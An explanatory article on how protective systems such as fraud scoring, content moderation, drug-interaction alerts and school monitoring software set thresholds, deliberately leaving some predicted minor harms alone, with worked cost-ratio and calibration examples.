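# Protective AI systems that let predicted minor harms happen

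## Why would a protective system let a predicted harm happen?

Many organisations use AI systems to prevent harm. Social networks use them to find abusive posts, banks to find fraudulent payments, and hospitals to warn doctors about risky prescriptions. These systems predict far more harm than they act on, and their operators intend this. Three invented cases illustrate this.

Someone comments under a football video that another fan is an idiot. The site's software estimates a 60% chance that the comment breaks the rule against insults. The site automatically removes comments only at 90% or above, so this one stays up.

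A customer pays £5 to an online shop that she has never used. Her bank's software estimates a 4% chance that the payment is fraudulent. The bank blocks payments of that size only when the estimate reaches 30%, so the money goes through.

A doctor prescribes a tablet that can cause slight drowsiness when combined with one the patient already takes. The hospital's prescribing software lists the interaction as "mild". The hospital shows doctors only serious interactions, so no warning appears.

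### From forecast to action or silence

In all three cases, the software worked as intended and followed the same steps. It produced a *harm forecast*, an estimate of how likely a harm is, how severe it would be, or both. The forecast was a likelihood for the comment and the payment, and for the tablets it was a grade of *severity*, meaning how bad the harm is if it occurs. Somebody had also chosen a *threshold*, the forecast value above which the system acts. Each forecast fell below its threshold, so the result was *deliberate non-intervention*, which means leaving a case alone despite forecasting some harm in it.

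Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built the same chain into a software assistant that offers help unasked. The assistant estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely the user is to accept it. It offers help only if the chance of acceptance exceeds a threshold, which the designers derive from the harm of interrupting needlessly and the harm of staying silent when the user needs help. Since both errors do some harm, neither constant interruption nor constant silence is a safe default.

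In a larger invented example, a bank's system scores 10,000 payments in a morning and stops 120 of them. Of the 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent.

| | Fraudulent | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| System stops the payment | 60 (correct interventions) | 60 (false alarms) |
| System lets it through | 40 (misses) | 9,840 |

The *prevalence* of fraud, its share of all cases, including those the system left alone, is 1%. A *false alarm* is an intervention where no harm would have occurred, and a *miss* is a harm that occurs after the system chose not to intervene. *Precision*, the share of interventions that were correct, is 60 out of 120, or 50%. The bank can usually raise its precision by stopping fewer payments, but then it misses more fraud. It can reduce misses by stopping more payments, but then it annoys more honest customers. It needs a better forecast to raise precision and reduce misses at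 the same time.

A protective system also needs *calibrated* forecasts, meaning that its predicted probabilities match how often the harms occur. If a bank's fraud score is calibrated, about 10% of the payments scored at 10% turn out to be fraudulent. A bank that sets its threshold on a badly calibrated score does not know how much fraud it has agreed to tolerate.

### Two meanings of "minor"

People call a predicted harm minor for two different reasons. It may be likely but slight, as with the rude comment, or serious but unlikely. For example, a school's monitoring software might give a pupil's joke about violence a one-in-2,000 chance of being a real plan.

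The usual way to combine the probability and severity of a harm is to multiply them, which gives the *expected harm*. A 50% chance of losing £10 and a 0.05% chance of losing £10,000 both have an expected harm of £5, so a system that ranked cases by expected harm alone would treat them identically.

The two risks affect customers very differently. If 10,000 customers each face the first risk, about 5,000 of them lose £10, whereas if they each face the second, about five lose £10,000. The total is £50,000 either way, but most people can absorb the loss of £10, while £10,000 may be everything a person has saved. Repeating the risks does not remove this difference. A customer who runs either risk a hundred times loses £500 on average. With the £10 risk, the actual loss will be close to £500. With the £10,000 risk, the customer has a 95% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of losing £10,000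 or more.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the multiplication for this reason. Writing for engineers who assess hazards such as nuclear reactors, they argued that probability *times* consequence equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance, and proposed probability *and* consequence instead. They defined risk as a list of everything that might happen, with the likelihood and damage of each entry. The damage can have several dimensions, such as lives and property, which matters for systems whose harms are not measured in money. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the EU's AI Act likewise defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, without specifying how to combine them.

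The two risks also differ for whoever has to justify the choice. A bank can refund 5,000 small losses and show that the total was about what it had expected. Five ruined customers are harder to explain, and an accurate forecast may not help much. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 account by Britain's workplace-safety regulator, HSE, of how it reaches its decisions, says that after certain rare and terrible events people lose trust in both those who created the hazard and the regulator, "however remote" the chance was beforehand and however good the precautions were. The reaction is strongest where many people could die at once, where the victims are vulnerable, such as children, or where some people bear the risk while others benefit. HSE's examples were railways, nuclear power and genetic modification, so the argument applies more readily to a school's threat-detection software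 than to a stolen £10,000.

Expected harm is still useful despite these limits, because a system that handles millions of cases needs some figure to compare with a threshold, and its designers can give ruinous losses extra weight. But the limits do mean that calling a harm "minor" doesn't fully describe it.

People can also disagree about which harms are slight, because a category that is slight on average can still contain serious cases. In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, would focus its automatic filters on illegal content and high-severity violations. For less severe violations, it would wait until somebody reported them. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, objected that the company would now wait for reports of bullying, harassment and self-harm as well (Fortune, 2025).

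### Four reasons for holding back

Meta would also require much higher confidence before its filters removed anything. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would therefore "catch less bad stuff", but said the filters were taking down a great deal that broke no rule.

False alarms hurt innocent people, sometimes badly. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes Gaggle, a program that scans what pupils write on school accounts. In Tennessee, it flagged a 13-year-old girl's offensive joke, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother said that the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell, and that anyone who had read the context would have seen no threat. In Lawrence, Kansas, Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 from homework. The same officials credited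 the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, so the figures don't show that Lawrence should have switched it off, only how many wrong alerts a district may have to accept to get the right ones. Victims of a false alarm also can't count on a quick correction. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) found that users whose accounts Meta had deleted by mistake could often appeal only to more AI.

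That problem is partly one of staffing, because people have to review the doubtful cases and reviewers are scarce. A fraud investigator who spends an hour on £5 payments has an hour less for £5,000 ones, so a low threshold can leave the serious cases waiting longer. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, cites a Meta employee who described moderation as running on "skeleton teams", some of them cut at times by half or two-thirds. The employees are anonymous, and Meta replied that in its own tests its newer AI makes 13% fewer mistakes than human moderators. Both accounts can be true, because if the AI makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but takes twice as many decisions, the total number of mistakes still rises by 74%. The scarcity is also partly Meta's own doing, since the employees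 were describing the effect of layoffs. If a company cuts its reviewers and then raises its threshold because it has too few of them, the higher threshold is a result of its decision to cut them.

Software can save effort in the same way. The assistant that Fu and colleagues designed runs a slow, resource-intensive second assessment only when its first estimate is close to the threshold, where the extra work is most likely to change the outcome.

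People can also become less responsive to warnings as warnings multiply, a decline called *alert fatigue*. A drug-interaction alert interrupts a doctor or pharmacist in the middle of a task to explain what might go wrong and often to recommend a change. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* puts the *override rate*, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss without changing what they do, at up to 90%. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013) warn in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* that clinicians may come to ignore clinically significant alerts along with the rest. If so, a trivial warning not only takes time to dismiss but also makes clinicians less likely to act on the next serious one. A high override rate does not prove that this is happening, since a doctor may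 dismiss an alert because she already knew about the interaction and had planned for it.

The remaining reason, which applies even when the alarm is correct, is that *interventions do harm of their own*. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested an alert that came close to forbidding doctors to prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, together with a particular antibiotic. The combination exposes patients to severe bleeding, according to *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), a summary on AHRQ PSNet, the US health research agency's patient-safety site. Doctors gave up the order after 57.2% of the near-blocking alerts, against 13.5% of alerts in the comparison group. But the alert also made four patients wait too long for a drug they needed, and the university's review board ended the trial after six months because of that danger.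 Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four came to harm.

In an example from outside medicine, Lurye reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary psychiatric hospitalisations. Some of those children may well have been in danger. A lawyer who works on such cases told Lurye that a great many children remember the experience as traumatic and unhelpful to their mental health.

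A monitor can be good at telling failures from successes and still be useless for deciding when to intervene. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that raise an alarm when a robot seems about to fail at its task, and compared acting on those alarms with never intervening. In the two main test conditions, where the robot's control software was already strong, it found no evidence that acting on any monitor's alarms led to lower losses. The researchers then chose new alarm thresholds to minimise losses, and in five of eight configurations the best threshold they found produced no alarms on the held-out test cases. They caution that this is not a general case against intervening, and a robot dropping a cup is very different from a patient bleeding.

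### Failures to detect, and responses short of blocking

Deliberate non-intervention is easy to confuse with a failure to detect, because the victim's experience is the same. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching inside wasn't risky, while anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. A system that fails to detect a fraud is like the man. A bank that released the payment because its software put the chance of fraud at 20%, below a 30% threshold, is like someone who had reason to suspect a snake.

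The two cases call for different remedies. After a failure to detect, the bank needs better forecasts. If the forecast was sound and the harm happened anyway, the bank needs to check whether its threshold was in the right place. It may have been, since one in five payments with a 20% score *should* turn out fraudulent. Responsibility may differ too. Gilfix and Gicqueau argue in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that a bank's stored alerts may shape lawsuits over what it knew before it released a suspect payment. The line between the two cases is not perfectly sharp, because software that scores everything will give almost every case some small chance of harm. A fraud with a score of 0.01% is, for practical purposes, one that the system failed to detect.

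In *silent mode*, an organisation runs a system that records its forecasts but shows them to nobody, typically to find out how good they are before anyone relies on them. Nobody looks at an individual case and decides not to intervene.

Between silence and a full block there is a range of *graduated responses*, weaker actions that prevent some of the harm at a lower cost to those who turn out to be innocent. The common ones are:

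- a notice that the user can consult but that does not interrupt;
- a warning that the user must dismiss, sometimes by giving a reason;
- reduced reach, where a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people;
- a delay, such as a hold on a payment while the customer thinks again;
- a request for proof of identity before the action goes ahead.

Hospitals often arrange their drug alerts this way. InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable* describes three tiers: life-threatening interactions trigger a hard stop, moderately serious ones trigger an alert that the doctor can override by giving a reason, and the rest produce a notice that does not interrupt. For *Drug-drug interactions that should be noninterruptive in order to reduce alert fatigue* (2013), Phansalkar, van der Sijs and colleagues convened an expert panel, which listed 33 kinds of interaction that do not justify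 an interruption. At one institution, these made up 36% of the interactions displayed. The panel recommended no longer interrupting doctors about them, which leaves room for showing the information in a quieter way.

How a system responds can matter as much as the threshold at which it responds. In the robot tests, replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery manoeuvre cut the extra penalty from intervening by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but even then no monitor clearly beat leaving the robot alone in the two main conditions. Gaggle's chief executive made a similar point about the arrest in Tennessee, telling Lurye that the software was there to let schools step in early and that he wished the school had treated the girl's joke as "a teachable moment".

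## How is the line between acting and not acting calculated?

The best threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

Suppose a system estimates that a case has a probability *p* of turning out harmful. If the system acts, it has a 1 − *p* chance of raising a false alarm. If it holds back, it has a *p* chance of a miss. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss, where each cost is how much worse things turn out than if the system had chosen correctly. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *F* and holding back costs *p* × *M*. The system should act when holding back would cost more:

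*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

The right-hand side equals *F* − *p* × *F*. Adding *p* × *F* to both sides gives *p* × (*F* + *M*) > *F*, and dividing by *F* + *M* gives the threshold:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

For example, if a false alarm causes a loss of 1 and a miss causes a loss of 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. Both losses can be measured in pounds, hours or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both. Readers can check the result in the table, which uses 100 cases at each of three forecasts.

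| Forecast for each case | Cost of acting on all 100 | Cost of leaving all 100 alone | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 false alarms × 1 = 95 | 5 misses × 9 = 45 | Leave alone |
| 10% | 90 false alarms × 1 = 90 | 10 misses × 9 = 90 | Equal |
| 20% | 80 false alarms × 1 = 80 | 20 misses × 9 = 180 | Act |

At a forecast of 5%, the system lets five harms happen in every 100 cases, because preventing them would mean 95 false alarms.

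The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so making both twice as bad doesn't change it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%.

### Where the rule came from

Weather forecasters used a version of this rule before doctors did. *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (Thompson, 1972), a report for NASA, considers someone who can either pay a cost *C* to protect against bad weather or risk a loss *L*. That person should pay for protection when the probability of bad weather exceeds *C* / *L*. Thompson cited a formal derivation of this *cost–loss model* that he and Brier had published in 1955.

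The cost–loss formula is equivalent to *F* / (*F* + *M*). *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable about a shepherd boy whose false alarms teach the villagers to ignore him. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they run to help, responding costs $60. If a wolf would take three sheep worth $200 each, the loss is $600. The boy should therefore call for help whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60 / 600, or 10%. A false alarm wastes $60, so *F* is 60. A miss costs the villagers $600 in sheep but saves them the $60 cost of responding, so it leaves them $540 worse off than responding would have, and *M* is 540. The threshold is then 60 / (60 + 540), which is also 10%.

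Thompson also estimated the value of good thresholds by combining forecast records with a survey of weather losses in American farming and industry. He put the potential savings at $739 million a year. More accurate forecasts would save $417 million, and the other $322 million would come from telling people how uncertain the existing forecasts were, so that they could make better decisions. The figures are rough because many firms had only estimated their losses, but they suggest that choosing the right threshold can be worth nearly as much as improving the forecast.

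*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) credits the first derivation in medicine to two papers by Pauker and Kassirer, from 1975 and 1980. A doctor who doesn't know whether a patient is ill weighs the benefit of treating a sick person, which corresponds to *M*, against the harm of treating a healthy one, which corresponds to *F*.

Doctors can often order a test before they decide. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) therefore derived two thresholds in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, she should treat at once, because a test would add risk and is unlikely to change her mind. Between the two, she should test. The software assistant described earlier works similarly, making a slower second assessment only when its first estimate is close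 to the threshold.

### Working backwards from a threshold

The formula also works in reverse. A system that acts at a threshold *t* treats a miss as (1 − *t*) / *t* times as bad as a false alarm. A bank that blocks payments at a 30% chance of fraud treats a missed fraud as about 2.3 times as bad as a blocked honest payment. A site that removes comments only when it is 90% sure they are insults treats a wrongful removal as nine times as bad as an insult left up. A platform that bans advertisers only when it is 95% sure of fraud treats a wrongful ban as 19 times as bad as a fraudster left in place.

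The calculation is useful because organisations often publish a threshold without saying how they weighed misses against false alarms. Dominitz and Manski discuss an American Society of Clinical Oncology guideline that recommends considering a drug to reduce breast cancer risk when a woman's predicted chance of developing invasive cancer within five years is above 1.66%. By the formula, that cut-off implies that a miss is about 59 times as bad as a false alarm. The panel may never have thought in these terms, and "considering" a drug is a weaker step than prescribing it. But anyone who thinks the ratio is too high or too low has a specific reason to object to the cut-off.

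The reverse calculation goes wrong if the system's scores are not true probabilities. For example, a platform may remove posts that score 90% when only 70% of the posts with that score break the rules. In *Fairness On The Ground*, Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) at Facebook avoided this problem by looking at outcomes. For each group of people, they measured the share of cases right at the line that turn out to be violations, which they called the *prevalence at the threshold*. If 80% of one group's borderline posts break the rules and 60% of another's do, the platform is treating a wrongful removal as four times as bad as a miss for the first group, but only 1.5 times as bad for the second. The researchers treated what the trade-off ought to be as a separate question of values that no measurement can settle.

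### What the formula assumes

The formula requires calibrated forecasts and a common unit for both losses, which is difficult to find when one is money and the other is free speech or a life. The threshold also has to vary with the losses, so a bank might set a lower one for large payments than for small ones.

The calculation also assumes that *the intervention works*. If the villagers drive off the wolf only half the time, responding to a real wolf saves $300 on average instead of $600, and the threshold doubles to 20%. If they succeed less than one time in ten, they should stay at work even when they are certain that the wolf is there. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends Pauker and Kassirer's threshold to include the probability that the treatment succeeds. Similarly, if the breast-cancer drug prevented only half of the cancers,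 the 1.66% cut-off would imply that cancer is roughly twice as bad, compared with the treatment, as the figure of 59 suggests.

An offer of help also fails if the user turns it down. The assistant that Fu and colleagues built therefore interrupts to offer help only if the chance that the user accepts is above *F* / (*F* + *n* × *M*), where *n* is the probability that the user needs help. If *F* is 1 and *M* is 9, that threshold is 10% for a user who certainly needs help and about 53% for a user with a 10% chance of needing it.

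This refinement did not help when it relied on poor estimates. In a test that isolated the choice of threshold, Fu and colleagues compared the adjustable threshold with a fixed one of 50%. The fixed threshold caught 92% of the moments when help was wanted, against 72% for the adjustable one, and 28% of its interruptions were false alarms, against 32%. Fu and colleagues attribute this to uncalibrated estimates of need, so a designer who cannot trust the estimates may do better with a fixed threshold.

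The formula compares expected harms, so it gives no extra weight to ruinous losses unless designers include that weight in the costs. Thompson therefore also calculated results for users with little capital, who want to limit their largest losses as well as their average ones.

Finally, the formula treats each case as if it were the only one. In practice, cases compete for reviewers' time and for people's attention.

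### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose the formula gives a fraud team a threshold of 10%. One day, 500 cases exceed it, but the team has time to review only 120. It makes sense to rank the cases by how much good a review would do and take the top 120. If all the frauds are equally serious and all the reviews take equally long, those are the 120 cases most likely to be fraud. If the lowest score among them is 35%, the threshold that day is effectively 35%. The other 380 cases also deserved a review, but the team doesn't have time for them.

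If the frauds differ in size, the team should rank them by expected loss instead, so that a £5,000 payment with a 20% chance of fraud comes before a £5 payment with a 60% chance.

Limited capacity also makes it harder to infer an organisation's values from its threshold. The bank's 35% threshold comes from the size of its team, so nobody there needs to believe that a miss is only 1.9 times as bad as a false alarm, as the threshold seems to imply. A critic would first need to find out whether the organisation was short of staff.

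Some designers start by limiting how many alerts the system can send. In *From Sentiment to Signal*, Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026) propose intensive care software that would alert staff when a patient's written notes and physical measurements imply different levels of risk. They argue that the designers and the clinical team should agree on a maximum number of alerts before anyone trains the model. In their example, the software scores each patient in a 20-bed unit six times a day, for a total of 120 scores. If 5% of the scores trigger an alert, staff receive six alerts a day, or about 2,190 a year. If only 20% of those alerts call for action, roughly five of the six are useless. If the staff will instead accept at most two alerts a day and want at least one in three to be useful (a precision of at least 33%), no more than 1.7% of scores can trigger an alert. They stress that these numbers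 are not recommendations, and that the right limit depends on staffing and the consequences of a miss, among other things.

The example doesn't show how many useful alerts a unit loses by sending fewer, but its figures allow a calculation. Six alerts a day at 20% precision include 1.2 useful ones, and two at 33% include about 0.67. Cutting from six to two therefore loses roughly one useful alert every two days, or 195 a year. It also avoids about 3.5 useless alerts a day, or 6.5 for each useful one lost. If missing a useful alert is more than 6.5 times as bad as receiving a useless one, the formula favours six alerts. A unit might still prefer two if it expected its staff to stop responding, but it should know how many useful alerts it would lose.

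Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Determining a Clinically Applicable Cutoff in AI Algorithms for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, tried a workload limit on real records. They used data from 48,790 admissions to a South Korean hospital, where software scored ward patients from 0 to 100 on their risk of a cardiac arrest or an unplanned move to intensive care. They compared several ways of choosing the cut-off:

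| Method | Cut-off score | Dangerous readings flagged | Alarms per 100 patient-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youden's index | 15 | 78% | 19.2 |
| Workload limit | 29 | 59% | 6.4 |
| F1 score | 60 | 19% | 0.7 |

*Youden's index* is a common statistical method that maximises the sum of two rates: the share of harmful cases a system flags and the share of harmless ones it leaves alone. It doesn't explicitly weigh misses against false alarms, but the threshold it produces implies a weighting. With a calibrated score, that threshold is the average risk, so the alarm sounds for every patient above it. In these data, about one reading in 400 came before an emergency, so the method in effect treated a miss as about 400 times as bad as a false alarm. The *F1 score*, which balances precision against the share of harmful cases flagged, led to a threshold so high that the system missed four-fifths of the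 dangerous readings.

To limit workload, Jang and colleagues looked for a cut-off that would produce 3 to 10 alarms per 100 patient-days, a range taken from earlier research. Their cut-off produced two-thirds fewer alarms than the one chosen by Youden's index, but it flagged a quarter fewer of the dangerous readings and reduced the average warning time from 255 minutes to 219. The study used old records and did not measure whether patients would have done better, so it is unknown whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Several of the researchers work for the company that developed the software.

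### When warnings compete for attention

Reviewers' time is not the only limit. Because of alert fatigue, an extra warning can also weaken the response to all the others.

Suppose a hospital's software finds 100 risky prescriptions in a week, 10 of them grave and 90 minor. If it shows all 100 alerts and doctors respond to half of them, they catch 5 of the grave cases. If it shows only the 10 grave alerts and doctors respond to 90%, they catch 9. The software therefore prevents more grave harm when it doesn't show the minor alerts.

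The numbers are invented. When the software showed everything, doctors also caught 45 minor cases, and now they catch none. Missing those 45 to catch four more grave cases is worthwhile only if a grave case is more than about 11 times as bad as a minor one. The result also depends heavily on how much the response improves. If it rose only from 50% to 55%, the hospital would catch an average of half a grave case more, and a grave case would have to be 90 times as bad to justify hiding the minor alerts. If the response did not improve, hiding them would only do harm.

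In the original version, the 90 minor alerts led the hospital to miss four grave harms it would otherwise have caught, or about one for every 22 minor alerts. Even correct minor alerts have this effect, so the threshold for showing one should be higher than the simple formula gives.

Roulston and Smith calculated how much higher the warning threshold should be, assuming that people comply with fewer warnings as the threshold falls and false alarms become more common. In one version of their model, protection cost 1% of the potential loss, so the standard rule would issue a warning whenever the chance of harm exceeded 1%. This version assumed that highly confident forecasts were fairly common and that people were slightly intolerant of false alarms. With a 1% threshold, about 40% of people would comply with a warning. The best threshold was about 30%, at which nearly 80% would comply. Raising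 the threshold from 1% to about 30% cut the average cost by more than half.

The benefit was much smaller, under 5%, when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms. Such people respond only to near-certain warnings, which are rare, so no threshold helps much. Roulston and Smith acknowledged that nobody understood well how compliance depends on false alarms. They noted that the UK Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather at a threshold of 60%, far higher than the usual costs would justify, and suggested that imperfect compliance might be a good reason for this. That is possible, but an organisation that dislikes criticism for false alarms could choose the same threshold and give the same explanation.

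### When the costs are unknown or disputed

Decision theorists have a method called *minimax regret* for choosing when some of the numbers are unknown. Regret is how much worse the result of a choice is than the result of the best choice someone could have made with the missing information. They find the largest possible regret for each option and pick the option where it is smallest.

Dominitz and Manski apply it mainly to cases where the costs are known but the probability is not. With the earlier costs of 1 and 9, the threshold is 10%. Suppose the chance of harm is somewhere between 2% and 30%. If the system acts, its regret is largest when the true chance is 2%. Acting then costs 0.98 and holding back would have cost 0.18, a regret of 0.8. If the system holds back, its regret is largest when the true chance is 30%. Holding back then costs 2.7 and acting would have cost 0.7, a regret of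 2. The system should act because acting has the smaller maximum regret. Under this method, the system should act whenever the midpoint of the possible range, here 16%, is above the threshold. If the chance could be anything from 0% to 100%, the midpoint is 50%, so the system should act whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm.

Dominitz and Manski also used this measure to test combinations of forecasts and thresholds. They simulated a population of four equally common groups and searched 194,481 combinations of the groups' risks for the one that made each policy look worst. On their scale, a regret of 1 is the difference between being healthy and being ill without treatment. In one simulation, treatment was much more burdensome for some groups than for others, so the ideal thresholds ranged from 10% to 90%:

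- With perfect forecasts and the right threshold for each group, the maximum regret was zero.
- With no data at all, it was 0.20, because a planner could treat the groups for which treatment was easy and leave the others alone.
- With perfect forecasts and the best single threshold for everyone, it was 0.28.

A planner with perfect forecasts could thus do worse than one with no data by applying the same threshold to everyone. These are worst cases, and a uniform threshold may do well in ordinary ones. It is also easier to explain and check, advantages that the simulation leaves out.

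The formula's threshold was not always the best when the forecasts were poor. In another simulation, the costs were the same for all four groups, so the formula gave a threshold of 50%. The forecasting method gave everyone the population's average risk, although the planner knew that the true risk rose from the first group to the fourth. Keeping the threshold at 50% led to a maximum regret of 0.25. Using a different threshold for each group, falling in steps from 80% for the safest to 20% for the riskiest, reduced the maximum regret to 0.08, because the thresholds accounted for the differences in risk that the forecasts ignored.

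Dominitz and Manski show that much of their analysis carries over with small changes when the losses from errors are unknown, but they don't simulate that case. A simple example shows how it might work. Suppose everyone assigns a loss of 1 to a false alarm, but some people assign a loss of 3 to a miss and others assign 12. Their thresholds for acting are 25% and about 8%. They don't need to settle the disagreement in most cases, since both groups would leave a case with a 5% chance of harm alone and act on one with a 40% chance. They disagree only about cases in between. At a 15% chance of harm, acting brings a regret of 0.40 if the loss from a miss is really 3, while holding back brings a regret of 0.95 if it is really 12. Under minimax regret, the better choice is to act, because the largest possible regret is smaller.

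The method has weaknesses as a way to settle disputes. It depends entirely on the extreme estimates, so anyone who wants a lower threshold can get one by exaggerating the cost of a miss. It also gives different answers depending on which cost is in dispute, so people must agree on that before they use it. Suppose they agree that a miss costs 12 but disagree about whether a false alarm costs 1 or 4. The two sides' thresholds are again 8% and 25%, but the method now recommends holding back in the 15% case.

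The system could also recognise that a cost is missing and refuse to decide. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, tested whether small language models could do this. They chose small models because many organisations cannot send private data to an outside provider or wait for a large model to answer. They noted that earlier tests had found the most advanced models imperfect but fairly coherent.

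Researchers took 200 cases from 20 public datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and education, and described each one in plain language. One case was a student who had passed none of nine first-year courses. The researchers first asked each of six models how likely the student was to drop out. In a separate conversation, they gave the model the same facts and set the cost of unnecessary support at 100 and the cost of failing to help a student who then drops out at 1,000. The model had to estimate the probability again and decide whether to intervene. The correct threshold for intervening, which the researchers did not reveal, was a dropout probability of about 9%.

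When the models answered without showing their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had just given. The models also changed their probabilities once they saw how bad each error would be, although the evidence was the same. This is a serious fault in a protective system because the formula already lowers the threshold when a miss would be very harmful, so a model that also raises its probability counts the severity twice.

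In their main test of missing information, Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs in half of the cases with an irrelevant detail of similar length, such as how long the intervention takes. The correct response in these cases was to give a probability, name the missing cost or costs and make no decision. When the untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Asking them to reason step by step or showing them a worked example helped the larger models, but none exceeded 87%. After training on examples, five of the six models reached at least 93%, and the smallest Gemma model reached 85%.

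When no cost was missing, the trained models still misapplied the costs in 12% to 27% of cases. Yamin and colleagues got better results by using one model to check whether the information was complete and another, trained only to decide, to handle the complete cases. For five of the six models, this arrangement handled 88% to 99% of all cases correctly. The score measures whether a decision follows from the model's own probability, so a model could score well even if its forecasts were badly wrong. In a live system, refusing to decide has the same effect as choosing not to act, unless somebody supplies the missing cost in time.

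## When can a harm forecast be trusted?

A bank can check whether its fraud scores are calibrated once it knows which of its past payments were fraudulent. It groups the payments by score and compares each group's average score with the share that turned out to be fraud. Here is an invented example with 1,000 payments:

| Average score | Payments | Frauds | Share fraudulent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
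| 1% | 600 | 6 | 1% | 0 points |
| 4% | 200 | 24 | 12% | 8 points |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0 points |
| 80% | 100 | 60 | 60% | 20 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots these results, with the score along the bottom and the actual share up the side. Perfectly calibrated scores would fall on a diagonal line. In this example, the 4% group is above the diagonal and the 80% group is below it.

The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.6 points, or 0.036. The *maximum calibration error* is the largest gap, 20 points.

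Both figures depend on how the bank groups the payments. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out inside a wide group. A narrow group can show a gap even when the scores are right, because a group of only five payments can have a fraud rate of 0% or 20% but never 10%, even if 10% was the correct score.

### Errors that change a decision

Suppose the bank's threshold for stopping a payment is 10%. The 80% group has the largest gap between forecast and true risk, but the error does no damage because the bank would also stop those payments at their true risk of 60%.

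The 4% group has a smaller gap, but it is the only group where the gap leads the bank to a wrong decision. Its true risk is 12%, so the bank should stop these payments, yet it lets them through. At the earlier costs of 1 for a false alarm and 9 for a miss, the 24 missed frauds cost 216, while stopping all 200 payments would have cost 176.

A calibration error matters only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the decision threshold. Close to the threshold, an error of one or two points is enough to do that, so a bank should check its scores there first. Bakalar and colleagues' prevalence at the threshold measures calibration at that point, whereas the expected calibration error averages over all scores, including those where no plausible error would change the decision.

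### Repairing the scores

The simplest repair is to replace each score with the rate observed in its group, so that 4% becomes 12% and 80% becomes 60%. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared this with several other methods:

- *Isotonic regression* also replaces scores with observed rates, but it chooses the groups from the data and never lets a higher score lead to a lower probability.
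- *Platt scaling* fits a smooth curve with two adjustable numbers. One stretches or squeezes the scores, and the other shifts them all up or down.
- *Temperature scaling* uses a single number, *T*, and divides the model's raw output by it before converting the output to a probability. A *T* above 1 makes the model less confident.

For a yes-or-no forecast, setting *T* to 2 takes the square root of the odds. A score of 95% has odds of 19 to 1, which become about 4.4 to 1, or 81%. A score of 5% rises to 19%. Neither score crosses 50%, so a system with a 50% threshold makes the same decisions. But a bank with a 10% threshold would now stop the payment that scored 5%.

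Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were more accurate than earlier ones but much too confident. Temperature scaling corrected the overconfidence surprisingly well on most of their datasets. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) describes temperature scaling as arguably the most common fix.

All these methods rely on past cases with known outcomes and on future cases resembling them. The outcomes can be hard to get. For example, a bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was fraudulent.

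### Calibration is not enough

The 1,000 payments in the example include 120 frauds, so the bank could give every payment a score of 12% and be perfectly calibrated overall. The score would be useless because it would not distinguish one payment from another. With a 10% threshold, the bank would stop all 1,000.

A useful score must also *rank* cases well, meaning that harmful cases usually score higher than harmless ones. Scores can rank cases well and still be poorly calibrated. If a bank halved all its scores, the ranking would stay the same but the probabilities would be wrong. Platt scaling (as long as it doesn't reverse the scores) and temperature scaling don't change the order of cases, so they can't improve a poor ranking.

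Whether ranking or calibration matters more depends on the decision. If all frauds are equally serious, the fraud team that can review only 120 cases a day just needs a good ranking. If it ranks cases by expected loss instead, badly calibrated scores can put them in the wrong order.

### Language models as moderators

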